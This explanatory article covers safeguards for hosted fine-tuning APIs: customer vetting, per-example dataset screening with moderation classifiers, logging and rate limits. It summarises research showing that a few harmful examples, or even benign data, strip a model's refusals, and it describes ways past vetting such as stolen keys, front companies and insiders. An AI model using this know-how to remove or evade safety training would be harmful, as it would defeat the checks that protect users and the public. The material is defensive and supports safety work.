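# Safeguards for fine-tuning APIs: vetting customers, screening datasets, logging and rate limits

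## What a fine-tuning API does and how it can be misused

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text, then trains it again to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or death threats. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. Businesses use it, for example, to make a model write in their house style or fill in their forms correctly.

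Some AI companies, called providers here, offer fine-tuning as a hosted service. The customer uploads a dataset through an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program sends requests to another), the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the retrained model through the same API. One training run on one dataset is called a job. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never leave the provider. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. Most of the detail here about the process comes from OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI is closing its service and will accept no new jobs from January 6, 2027.

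Training that teaches a model a house style can also make it stop refusing harmful requests. Some customers intend this, while others cause it without noticing.

### One job, from upload to use

Suppose a firm that sells heating controls wants an assistant to answer its customers' questions. It picks 400 good exchanges from its old support chats and writes each into a file as an example. Each example contains a standing instruction to the model, a customer's question, and the answer the firm wants the model to give. OpenAI requires at least ten examples for a fine-tuning job of this kind and reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples.

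The firm uploads the file and starts a job by naming the file, the base model and the training method. The provider's software goes through the examples, usually several times over; each full pass is an epoch. For every example it calculates how probable the model finds the firm's answer, and it adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning, or learning from example answers. In symbols, the training looks for the change Δθ to the original weights θ that minimises

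$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where m is the number of examples and, in example i, s is the standing instruction, u the user's question and a the wanted answer. Nothing in this sum refers to refusals. If a change to the weights makes the heating answers more probable and also makes the model readier to help a burglar, nothing in the calculation counts against it.

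Training takes minutes or hours. OpenAI saves a copy of the model at the end of each epoch, keeps the last three, and gives the firm a name for the finished model. The firm uses that name in its requests to get answers from the new model.

Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the example answers with a grader, a program that scores whatever the model writes. If the heating firm wants the model to diagnose faults, it could upload fault descriptions and a grader that gives one point for the correct part number and up to one more for the quality of the explanation. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the platform samples several answers to each prompt, runs the grader on them, and shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model has to succeed some of the time at the start, because if every answer scores zero, there is nothing to reinforce. OpenAI offered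 this only on o4-mini, which it scheduled for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

The provider can see much of this process. It knows which account submitted the job and holds every training example in full, including the answers in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the file may contain few or no answers and the grader largely defines the wanted behaviour, so a reviewer has to read the grader as well. The provider also records the answers the model produced during this training and the scores they got. OpenAI's record of a finished job lists the customer's organisation, the base model, the training file, the settings, the number of tokens trained on, and the start and finish times. The provider holds the retrained model and can test it with questions before the customer uses it. Later, every request and answer passes through the provider's servers. The provider cannot see what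 the customer intends or how the customer uses the answers.

### What happens to the refusals

Providers do not normally repeat the expensive safety training after a customer's fine-tuning job. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, points out that a hosted service therefore relies on an unstated assumption that the model will still refuse what the base model refused.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested that assumption on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and on Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, which anyone can download. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit, and gave them to each model before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

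| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary instruction dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training on the ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20. OpenAI was already screening uploads, according to its *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, but as far as the researchers could tell, their jobs set off none of its checks. The retrained model also complied with kinds of requests that the examples had not covered. Stanford HAI takes this as a sign that the training removed the restraint on what the model could already do, rather than teaching it new harmful skills.

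The ordinary datasets did less damage, but a rise from 5.5% to 31.8% is still substantial for a customer who meant no harm. Training settings more aggressive than the official guidelines recommend generally increased the damage.

These figures are now out of date, since OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retirements, gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and customers' fine-tuned versions of it. The findings of newer work depend heavily on whether the researchers could download the model or had to reach it through a provider.

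Studies of downloadable models have repeatedly found that fine-tuning on harmless data erodes safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, after making sure that neither dataset contained safety-related questions. Every fine-tuned model fulfilled more of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a standard test of refusals, than the original had. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B after training only on school mathematics problems, though harmful data caused a larger loss. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, treat the effect of harmless specialist data as established and try to repair it. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks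 Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take sound as input.

GPT-4o mini, the only hosted model in this newer work, gave the opposite result. Fraser and colleagues trained it on the same two datasets through OpenAI's service, and on average the retrained versions fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than the base model. They suspect that OpenAI had added its own safeguards during or after training, and the job's log did show a check against the usage policies before the model became available. As outside users, they could not separate the effect of the training from the effect of the safeguards. When the retrained models did comply with a request for abuse, however, the text was sometimes nastier than anything the base model had produced, including a threat to kill someone for voting.

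So the 2023 percentages are a poor guide to what a customer would get from a hosted service today. There is good evidence, mostly from fairly small models, that the weakness in the underlying models remains. How much of it shows in a hosted model seems to depend on what the provider does around the training, but the evidence for this is thin because it comes from one model from one provider.

### Why harmless data can do this

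One explanation is that safety training changes less than it appears to. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with the base models they came from and found that they differed mainly in the first few tokens of a reply. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting with a refusal prevents most harmful replies even in a model without safety training. The base Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers started its replies with the first words of an apologetic refusal, the figure fell to 2.1%.

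Safety training that mainly affects the first few words of a reply is easy to undo. When the same researchers fine-tuned the safety-trained version on 100 harmful examples, the opening tokens changed the most, and the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. They think the same shallowness probably explains why training on harmless data also weakens safety, though more slowly. That is plausible, but this measurement used harmful data.

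In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) examine how models word their refusals. Half of Llama 3 8B's replies to harmful instructions started with the same stock phrase. When they trained a model to give one fixed refusal, it learned the sentence in roughly 100 steps, about as fast as it learned a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. They argue that the model has memorised a string that has little connection with the rest of its language, so later training overwrites it easily. Refusals that explain what is wrong with the particular request lasted better, but still not well. The best Mistral 7B model trained on such refusals went from 10.5% harmful replies to 70.1% after further fine-tuning on harmless data, while models trained on other kinds of refusal ended at 73% to 87%. Stock phrasing can therefore explain only part of why fine-tuning weakens refusals.

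For a third line of evidence, Fraser and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on its own answers. The model's refusals weakened far less than when it was trained on the answers people had written, though the method and number of training rounds were the same. This suggests that the damage comes mainly from the novelty of the material rather than from training itself. The result fits catastrophic forgetting, a long-known effect in which learning something new damages what a neural network learned before.

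*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists work that offers three other explanations: safety behaviour may sit in a small, easily disturbed part of the weights, models may tend to revert towards their original training, and the customer's data may resemble the data used in safety training. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has settled how much each contributes. Providers face a difficulty because customers pay to put new material into a model, and choosing a harmless subject does not guarantee a harmless result.

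### Three kinds of customer

A malicious customer deliberately fine-tunes a model to write malware or threats, and may try to make the dataset look harmless. They will probably test the fine-tuned model.

A customer who weakens a model by accident does neither. Qi, Zeng and colleagues imagine someone fine-tuning a chatbot to teach high school students, trusting the original model's safety and taking no further precautions. The chatbot teaches well, and nobody notices that it has lost its refusals until a student asks for something the original model would have declined. The same could happen to the heating firm if fine-tuning on 400 examples of prompt, cheerful help makes its assistant comply with harmful requests too.

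The heating firm's assistant may instead go on refusing just as the base model did, which makes the firm's job harmless. The firm can upload the same kind of file in this case as in the accidental one. A provider may spot a malicious customer from the account or the data, but it generally has to examine the fine-tuned model to tell an accident from a harmless job.

"Harmful fine-tuning" is any fine-tuning that makes a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse, whether or not the customer intended it. The detection rate of a check for harmful fine-tuning is the share of harmful jobs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate jobs it flags.

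Suppose a provider runs 1,000 jobs in a month, 20 of them harmful, and a check flags 18 of the harmful jobs and 49 of the 980 legitimate ones. Its detection rate is 90% (18 out of 20) and its false positive rate is 5% (49 out of 980), but 49 of the 67 jobs it flags are legitimate. When harmful jobs are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most flagged jobs come from innocent customers.

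A check's detection rate also depends on the mix of harmful jobs. If ten of the 20 were deliberate and ten accidental, a check that caught every deliberate job and missed every accidental one would have a detection rate of 50%. The same check would score 100% if it were tested only on deliberate jobs.

### Where each safeguard acts

A provider can step in at several points in the life of a job.

| Point in the job | Safeguard |
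|---|---|
| Before the customer can train at all | Vetted access: the provider checks who the customer is and what the service is for |
| After upload, before training | Pointwise screening, which judges each example separately, and dataset-level screening, which looks for patterns across many examples |
| After training, before the customer can use the model | Tests of the retrained model's behaviour, in some designs by an auditing agent, a language model with tools that investigates the job and gives it a risk score |
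| While the customer uses the model | Monitoring of requests and answers |

Logging and rate limits apply to more than one row of the table. Logs record activity at every stage, so the provider can connect a suspicious request in March with a dataset from January. Rate limits cap how many jobs, examples or requests an account may submit in a given time, which restricts how often a customer can alter data that failed a check and try again. A provider can also stop offering fine-tuning.

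## Restricting fine-tuning to vetted customers

A provider can vet customers before letting them upload a dataset. This may require only a photo of a passport and a selfie, or it may involve a contract and a named person at the customer's organisation who is accountable for misuse.

### What the provider checks

Suppose the heating firm applies to a provider that vets its customers thoroughly. Someone at the firm must first prove their identity. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires an original government-issued ID from a supported country, and a selfie if OpenAI requests one. OpenAI rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital driving licences.

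The firm then gives the provider its legal name, address and registration or tax number, along with documents showing that the applicant may act for it. OpenAI may compare these with official registers. This check establishes whether the firm exists, but not whether it does the business it claims to do.

The firm also states its purpose. OpenAI may ask for an organisation's "activities or intended use" during ordinary verification. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form for organisations that want to use its models for biological work, requires the purpose to fit the applicant's institutional mission. A fine-tuning provider could also compare the stated purpose with the dataset later. If a firm that applied to train a model to answer questions about heating controls uploads 400 examples about explosives, a reviewer has grounds to stop the job and ask why.

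Contract terms make the firm's answers binding. Under OpenAI's terms for biology research, a false statement on the form is a material breach, and customers must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI also asks customers to declare that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by their own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It can suspend a customer without a refund. Such a contract depends on enforcement. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), which compares developers' rules, covers the difficulty of enforcing them and the drawbacks of doing so strictly.

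A provider may approve a customer only for particular models or training methods. It could let the heating firm train a small model on example answers straight away, but ask more questions before allowing reinforcement fine-tuning on a stronger one. OpenAI warns customers that approval for one product does not necessarily carry over to another.

The provider also needs to review its decision periodically, because firms change owners and staff leave. The biology terms leave most of this work to the customer, who must tell OpenAI when any answer on the form stops being true. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time, but the terms set no date for a new check.

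### How vetting reduces misuse

Vetting can turn people away, deter people who fear that the provider could identify them, and make a ban hard to evade. A check may achieve one of these effects without the others.

A check that is easy to pass turns few people away. In *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, Greenblatt describes getting verified for OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning about a month after the company opened it up. He had to submit photos of his ID and face, which OpenAI accepted immediately. A check that quick may catch a forged ID, but it can hardly assess what the applicant plans to train.

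Vetting can deter misuse even if the provider rejects no one. A customer who has shown a passport knows that the provider could trace a dataset full of death threats to them and give their name to the police. This probably works best on people with a job or a reputation to lose. It does little to stop someone who uses another person's papers or lives where the police will not act.

Identity checks are most useful for enforcing bans. Without them, a banned customer may need only a new email address and another payment card to return. OpenAI allows each individual to verify only one account or organisation, and it may block people who try to verify several. The company evidently regards new accounts as a common way round a ban, since in its developer guide *Safety checks* it tells developers to stop blocked users of their own products from "simply opening a new account".

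The instant check that Greenblatt passed could be worth having even if it is nearly useless for turning people away, because it ties an account to a face. If a provider uses a long questionnaire about purpose but does not verify identity, a rejected applicant can rewrite the answers and apply again under another name.

None of this measures how often vetting catches customers who would train a harmful model. OpenAI and Thinking Machines, the two providers this section covers, do not say in their public descriptions how many applicants they have rejected. Even if they did, no one could tell from that number how many of those applicants would have trained a harmful model, or how many people decided not to apply. The case for vetting therefore rests on reasoning about incentives and on what has happened when companies tried it.

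### What OpenAI's schemes cover

*OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) reported in April 2025 that OpenAI planned to require verification for some future models. OpenAI soon applied the scheme to reinforcement fine-tuning, announcing in *Fine-tuning updates* that verified organisations could start using it on o4-mini, its first reasoning model that customers could fine-tune.

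Supervised fine-tuning had looser requirements. On the same day, the company let customers on every paid tier use it to train the small GPT-4.1 nano model, according to McKay in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. Requiring more of customers who want to train a stronger model is reasonable, but the tighter identity check did not apply to the method with the best-known record of misuse. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had used supervised fine-tuning to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples.

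OpenAI's current help page on verification does not mention fine-tuning. OpenAI has also closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, so even those who pass verification cannot train a model there.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use, then lets its models give more detailed answers on dual-use topics, where the same knowledge could be used for medicine or for a weapon. It still blocks answers about weaponisation and watches for abuse. The document does not mention fine-tuning.

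OpenAI's special access is relevant to fine-tuning because some legitimate customers want a model that refuses less. A vaccine laboratory, for example, might otherwise try to train the refusals away. With special access, it can get fuller answers while OpenAI keeps control of the model's behaviour, and the laboratory does not end up with a model that also helps with unrelated crimes.

OpenAI has extended the approach to a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that the model would go to selected enterprise customers doing legitimate research under strong security controls. Institutions need separate approval to use it through the API, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. These programmes show that a provider can vet customers thoroughly when it thinks the risk justifies it, but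 they control the use of models OpenAI has trained rather than fine-tuning by customers.

### Tinker, from waitlist to open sign-up

Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, offers a fine-tuning service called Tinker. Customers can write their own training loops, which gives them more control over training than OpenAI's service did. When Tinker launched in October 2025, the company vetted users and said that automated checks for misuse would follow. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* describes a closed beta with a waitlist, offering open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba.

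The waitlist lasted about ten weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) dates its end to December 12, 2025. Thinking Machines wrote in its announcement, *Tinker*, that "Everybody can use Tinker now" and mentioned no misuse checks.

The current restrictions are mostly promises by the customer. Under Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026), last updated in January, customers must give accurate account details, must not hide their identity, and must not sell or transfer API keys without permission. They also confirm that they are not on a sanctions list and that no sanctioned party owns half or more of the business. The terms describe no passport check or review of the customer's intended use before access begins. They allow Thinking Machines to monitor use through automated or manual review but do not require it to,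 though it may well run the automated checks it promised.

Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (July 15, 2026) added rules for the company's own models. It forbids customers to remove a model's safeguards in order to produce prohibited content, which covers deliberate harmful fine-tuning quite directly. A rule like this gives the company grounds to close an account, but it doesn't stop a customer who agrees to it dishonestly unless someone checks for violations.

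Tinker also lets customers download the weights of certain open models after training them. Banning a customer does not take back weights they have already downloaded, so a check before training would matter more than it does on a service that keeps the weights on its own machines. But turning a customer away would achieve less, because anyone with enough computing power could train the same open-weight models elsewhere.

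| Scheme | Who can get in | What approval gives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's organisation verification | Applicants who pass the identity or business checks that OpenAI requests | Certain products and models; in 2025 this included reinforcement fine-tuning |
| OpenAI's life science special access | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use topics |
| OpenAI's trusted access for biology | Organisations with a verifiable identity and a suitable research purpose | Use of OpenAI's mainline models for approved biological work |
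| Tinker since December 2025 | Anyone who signs up and accepts the terms | Fine-tuning, with downloads of some open-weight models |

### The restricted releases of June 2026

Two episodes in June 2026 tested vetting under pressure. Both were about who could use a new model rather than about fine-tuning, but deciding whom to let in was difficult in much the same way.

OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers approved by President Trump's administration, which had requested the limit because it was worried about the model's use in cyberattacks. The administration had approved roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI objected to government approval as a long-term arrangement and said it expected to widen access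 within weeks.

A provider can know 20 customers well enough to talk to their security staff and notice when one of them does something odd. We can infer little from this about a service with thousands of customers, most of whom the provider will never speak to. The small number may also reflect the government's caution more than any limit on how many customers OpenAI could vet.

On June 12, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to block foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*, it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The article does not name a source for this.

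If that explanation is right, Anthropic had to shut out every American customer because it did not know their nationalities. A fine-tuning provider could end up in the same position. If it learns that someone is using its service to build malware models but has never recorded who its customers are, it can only suspend everyone or wait. Providers therefore have to vet customers in advance and record the particular facts that a later restriction might depend on. Email addresses and card numbers would not have helped Anthropic, and driving licences usually do not establish nationality either.

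When Anthropic restored Fable 5, the public version, it checked requests rather than sorting users by nationality. The government lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks, after Anthropic had patched a weakness that let users get round the model's protections. Requests that set off the new safeguards would go to a less capable model. Anthropic kept vetting for the riskier Mythos 5, which the article describes as focused on cybersecurity, and released it first to more participants in Glasswing, its programme for trusted organisations.

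### Who gets past the checks

A thief with a vetted customer's API key gets whatever access that customer has. The customer might notice a job it did not order, or it might not check its account for months. Thinking Machines requires customers to report a stolen account immediately, and OpenAI's biology programme allows 24 hours, but neither deadline helps until the customer discovers the theft.

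A front company can be properly registered, with a real director and tax number, and still act for somebody the provider would refuse. Thinking Machines' ownership rule covers this in principle, but it relies on customers to tell the truth. OpenAI's limit of one verification per person probably helps more against repeated attempts, since each new front company needs another person willing to be verified.

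Insiders are even harder to detect, because they work for the approved organisation. An employee at the heating firm could use its account to train a model for fraud, and the firm's good record would make the job look less suspicious. OpenAI's biology terms are meant to shift some of the monitoring to the customer. They mention background checks, regular access reviews, and separation of duties, which means that no single employee can carry out a sensitive action alone. A university hospital can probably manage these measures, but a start-up with three employees cannot separate many duties.

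Vetting is least useful against accidents. A heating firm can honestly pass every check and still accidentally remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 400 cheerful support chats.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that unvetted customers submit 1,000 fine-tuning jobs in a month, of which ten are deliberately harmful, ten are accidentally harmful and 980 are harmless. Vetting then keeps out eight of the ten malicious jobs. It also excludes a tenth of the others, one accidentally harmful job and 98 harmless ones, because some customers lack the required documents or won't share them. Of the 893 jobs left, 11 are harmful, nine of them by accident. Vetting has stopped most of the deliberate misuse, but the share of harmful jobs has fallen only from 2% to about 1.2%.

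The counts weight all harm equally, so they can understate the value of vetting. One customer building an extortion tool may do more damage than nine chatbots that have accidentally stopped refusing harmful requests. A provider worried mainly about deliberate misuse could reasonably accept these figures if it has another way to find the accidental cases.

### Who loses access

The 98 harmless jobs in that example would not be spread evenly across customers. An established company has registration papers, a legal department and perhaps an account manager at the provider. A start-up founded last month may have none of these, even if its purpose is better. OpenAI's life science programme requires a service agreement, and applicants request the form through their account representative, so a new biology company has to become a recognised customer before it can apply.

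ID checks can turn away legitimate customers, because some people object to handing over an ID at all. When OpenAI announced reinforcement fine-tuning on its developer forum, one user replied that the features sounded good but that the risk of providing government ID was slightly too high.

Other customers try to comply but fail verification. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, another thread on the forum, a customer reported failing because the software misjudged the language of a document. The customer was told that OpenAI did not support retries and that its support staff could not reset the process. OpenAI's current guidance allows retries or appeals in some cases, but staff still cannot override a result by hand or give detailed reasons for it. Individual complaints like these do not show how often honest applicants fail, but they do show that a cheap automated check can leave an honest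 applicant without recourse.

Foreign customers face extra obstacles. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a forum user asked whether a Russian passport would disqualify its holder wherever they lived. Another participant answered that Persona, the company that runs the checks, published very little about which countries it supported. Academic access can also depend on location. OpenAI offers laboratories at US universities a separate GPT-Rosalind plan, which doesn't include API access, so a laboratory elsewhere would need to qualify as an ordinary institutional customer.

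Independent safety researchers' work can look exactly like misuse. A researcher testing whether ten examples remove a model's refusals has to upload them. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says that its usage policies still apply to researchers and that they should appeal if they are suspended by mistake. Greenblatt expected OpenAI's default moderation to obstruct some safety research, and thought the company might agree to remove it. Permission in advance would be far more useful than an appeal after a suspension. If providers admit only large institutions, they also exclude outsiders who might find the next weakness in their checks.

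### Grading access by risk

The usual reply to these drawbacks is that a provider can vary its vetting, asking little of a customer who wants to train a weak model and more of one who wants a strong model or greater control over training. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* sets out a version of this approach. It places hosted fine-tuning between ordinary API use and full release of the weights, arguing that fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than ordinary use but still lets the provider monitor customers and revoke their access.

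Under this proposal, vetted defenders could get fine-tuning access to a powerful model before the public did. The company points to the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, who fine-tuned a model to find and repair software vulnerabilities. Vetted safety researchers could also examine a model's internal workings. Each expansion of access would depend on evidence from the previous stage.

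For the heating firm, graded access might mean a card payment and a basic identity check before training a small model. A new company could build a record at that level and apply for more access later. A safety researcher could not begin at that level because the research requires harmful data, so the provider would need a separate way to approve access based on the project. Thinking Machines has opened something close to this, a grant program for outside safety work, which the company had said it wanted to support on Tinker. *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (August 24, 2026) sets the program's rules.

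The scheme only works if the provider grades the risk correctly, and the base model's refusals are a bad guide to that. Thinking Machines used a better test on its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, then measured what they could do in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The fine-tuned versions remained comparable to open-weight models that were already available, which supported the decision to release the weights. A provider of hosted fine-tuning could run the same test before choosing how strictly to vet customers. If a model without refusals can do nothing especially dangerous, the provider has little reason to require a passport and a named security officer from everyone who wants to train it.

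This reply addresses most of the start-ups' complaint. It also addresses part of the researchers' complaint, if the separate routes are open in practice to people without a large institution behind them. It helps less when a firm is in a country whose IDs the provider will not accept at any level. Thinking Machines also admits that it has not decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

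The lightest customer checks would apply to the weakest models, but a model too weak to help with a biological weapon can still write threats or coach a fraudster. Most ordinary businesses would also fine-tune these models, including those that weaken a model's refusals without noticing. A provider that wants to keep access easy therefore has to screen the data customers upload and test the models that training produces.

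## Checking training examples one at a time

In pointwise screening, a provider scores each training example for harmful content, independently of the others, and acts on those that score too high. The provider can do this before training starts, without knowing anything about the customer.

### From file to verdict

The provider's software first splits the file into examples, and each example into the standing instruction, the user's question and the desired answer. It can do this because the file follows a fixed format. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide to the company's hosted service for fine-tuning models from OpenAI and others, specifies one example per line in a text format that labels each part. The service checks that the file is in this format and under 512 MB, and it won't run a job with fewer than ten examples. A file of death threats could pass these checks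 because they don't examine the content of the examples.

Screening software has to distinguish the question in a training example from the wanted answer, because training makes only the answer more probable. If a user asks how to poison a neighbour and the wanted answer is a refusal, the example teaches good behaviour, but software that scores the whole exchange as one block may flag it because the question is alarming. Software that scores the answer alone can miss harmful examples, since some answers are harmful only in light of the question. The software therefore has to score the answer in the context of the question.

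Next, a model called a moderation classifier estimates how likely the example is to contain various kinds of harmful content. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one that the company offers for free. For each text, it returns a score and a yes or no for each of 13 categories, plus one overall yes or no. The categories include hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and "illicit", which covers advice on committing crimes such as shoplifting.

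OpenAI's classifier is much better at detecting some categories of harmful text than others. OpenAI measures its precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and its recall, the share of harmful texts that it flags. Flagging more texts raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes this trade-off in a single number, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. The classifier scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.875 for violence, but only 0.747 for illicit advice, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment.

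The categories for instructions and advice are among those with weaker results. They matter a lot here because a customer who wants a model to help with crimes will train it on such answers. The figures are not strictly comparable across categories, since the measure tends to be lower for those with few harmful texts in the test set. They also date from September 2024 and come from public text rather than customers' training files. OpenAI says its classifiers may be biased in how they treat certain demographic groups, so a harmless sentence might score higher because of the group it mentions.

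The provider then decides what to do with examples that score above its thresholds. It can drop them and train on the rest, reject the whole file, or send the file to a human reviewer. Dropping them is convenient for the customer but leaves in whatever the classifier missed. Rejecting the file makes the customer look at the data again. A reviewer can consider context, but is slow and expensive and has to read the customer's private data, so a provider would probably reserve review for borderline files.

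### The rule in symbols

Let s be an example's highest score in any category, t the threshold, m the number of examples in the file and q the share of flagged examples that the provider permits. The rule for rejecting a file is then

$$f_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{reject if } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i > q$$

A provider can also set a separate threshold for each category and flag an example that reaches any of them. The fraction on the right is the flagged share of the file. Microsoft's *Transparency Note for Azure AI Studio safety evaluations* calls the same quantity the "defect rate" when it is measured on test datasets.

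Suppose a burglar alarm company uploads 1,000 old support chats. In 40 of them, an employee gave harmful advice, such as how to injure an intruder. The other 960 are harmless, though many mention break-ins and some mention weapons. The provider allows up to 3% of the chats to be flagged. The outcome depends on t as follows, using invented but plausible scores.

| Threshold t | Harmful examples flagged, of 40 | Harmless examples flagged, of 960 | Flagged share | Outcome |
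|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 2 | 2.2% | File accepted |
| 0.5 | 32 | 12 | 4.4% | File rejected |
| 0.2 | 38 | 60 | 9.8% | File rejected |

At 0.8 the provider accepts the file, and all 40 harmful answers go into training unless it also drops the flagged examples, which would leave 20. At 0.2, dropping the flagged examples would leave only two harmful answers, but the company would lose 60 good examples, most of them probably about break-ins, the subject it wanted the model to learn about.

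Now suppose the company reads its file, deletes all 40 bad chats and uploads the other 960. At a threshold of 0.5, the check flags 12 of them, or 1.25%, and the file passes. At 0.2, it flags 60, or 6.25%, and the provider rejects a file with nothing harmful in it. A lower threshold lets less harmful text through, but an honest customer may have no way to satisfy it.

The permitted share of flagged examples matters as much as the threshold for flagging them. A limit of 3% allows 30 flagged examples in a file of 1,000 and none in a file of ten. Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with only ten harmful examples, although those ten were the entire file. A provider may reasonably want to cap the number of flagged examples as well as their share.

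### Microsoft's data check

Microsoft announced its check on May 21, 2024, when it opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to more customers. The company's blog post *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024) gave two reasons for the new safety evaluations. Customers worried about accidentally removing a model's safeguards, and Microsoft wanted to stop bad actors from adapting powerful models. Checking the training data helps prevent accidental removal only when harmful text in the file would cause it.

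Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check that runs on the data before training starts. The service looks for four kinds of content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any above a set severity level, the job fails, and the customer gets a message that names the categories and asks for corrected data. Microsoft does not charge for the failed job. Microsoft says it does not store training data in connection with the evaluations and keeps only the final decision on whether the customer may deploy the model.

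Customers cannot change the thresholds, although Microsoft lets them configure the filters on each deployed model. A customer's post from February 2025 shows that the two systems work separately. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, wrote that her organisation had permission to modify its content filters, but the training job still failed. The error message gave a count of 70 for violence and referred to the validation file, which contains examples the customer holds back to measure progress, so Microsoft evidently screens that file too.

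Fixed thresholds make sense for a safeguard, because a malicious customer who could set t would set it high enough to let everything through. The drawback is that the same t applies to a children's tutor and to a company that needs violent posts in its data to train software to recognise them.

Microsoft doesn't give the severity level as a number or say what share of examples can be flagged before a job is stopped. If the permitted share is zero, as the wording suggests, a single mistake by the classifier can stop a job. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless example in a thousand and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the heating firm's file of 400 harmless chats is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%. Microsoft can reduce that risk by setting the severity level high, but then milder harmful content gets through.

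The choice of categories also affects which examples are caught. Advice on fraud or on writing malware does not obviously belong to any of Microsoft's four categories, whereas OpenAI's public classifier has a category for illicit acts. Microsoft's violence category, however, may be very wide. In its transparency note for a related evaluation tool, Microsoft counts descriptions of weapons and related entities, such as their manufacturers, as violent content. Under that definition, much of a military museum's catalogue would be violent content, and a fine-tuning job that used the catalogue would pass only if that content fell below the severity threshold.

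Microsoft's undated description of the data check, which was still online in November 2025, names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. By May 2026 Microsoft was also offering GPT-4.1 and several open-weight models for fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether the same check covers them.

### OpenAI's file check

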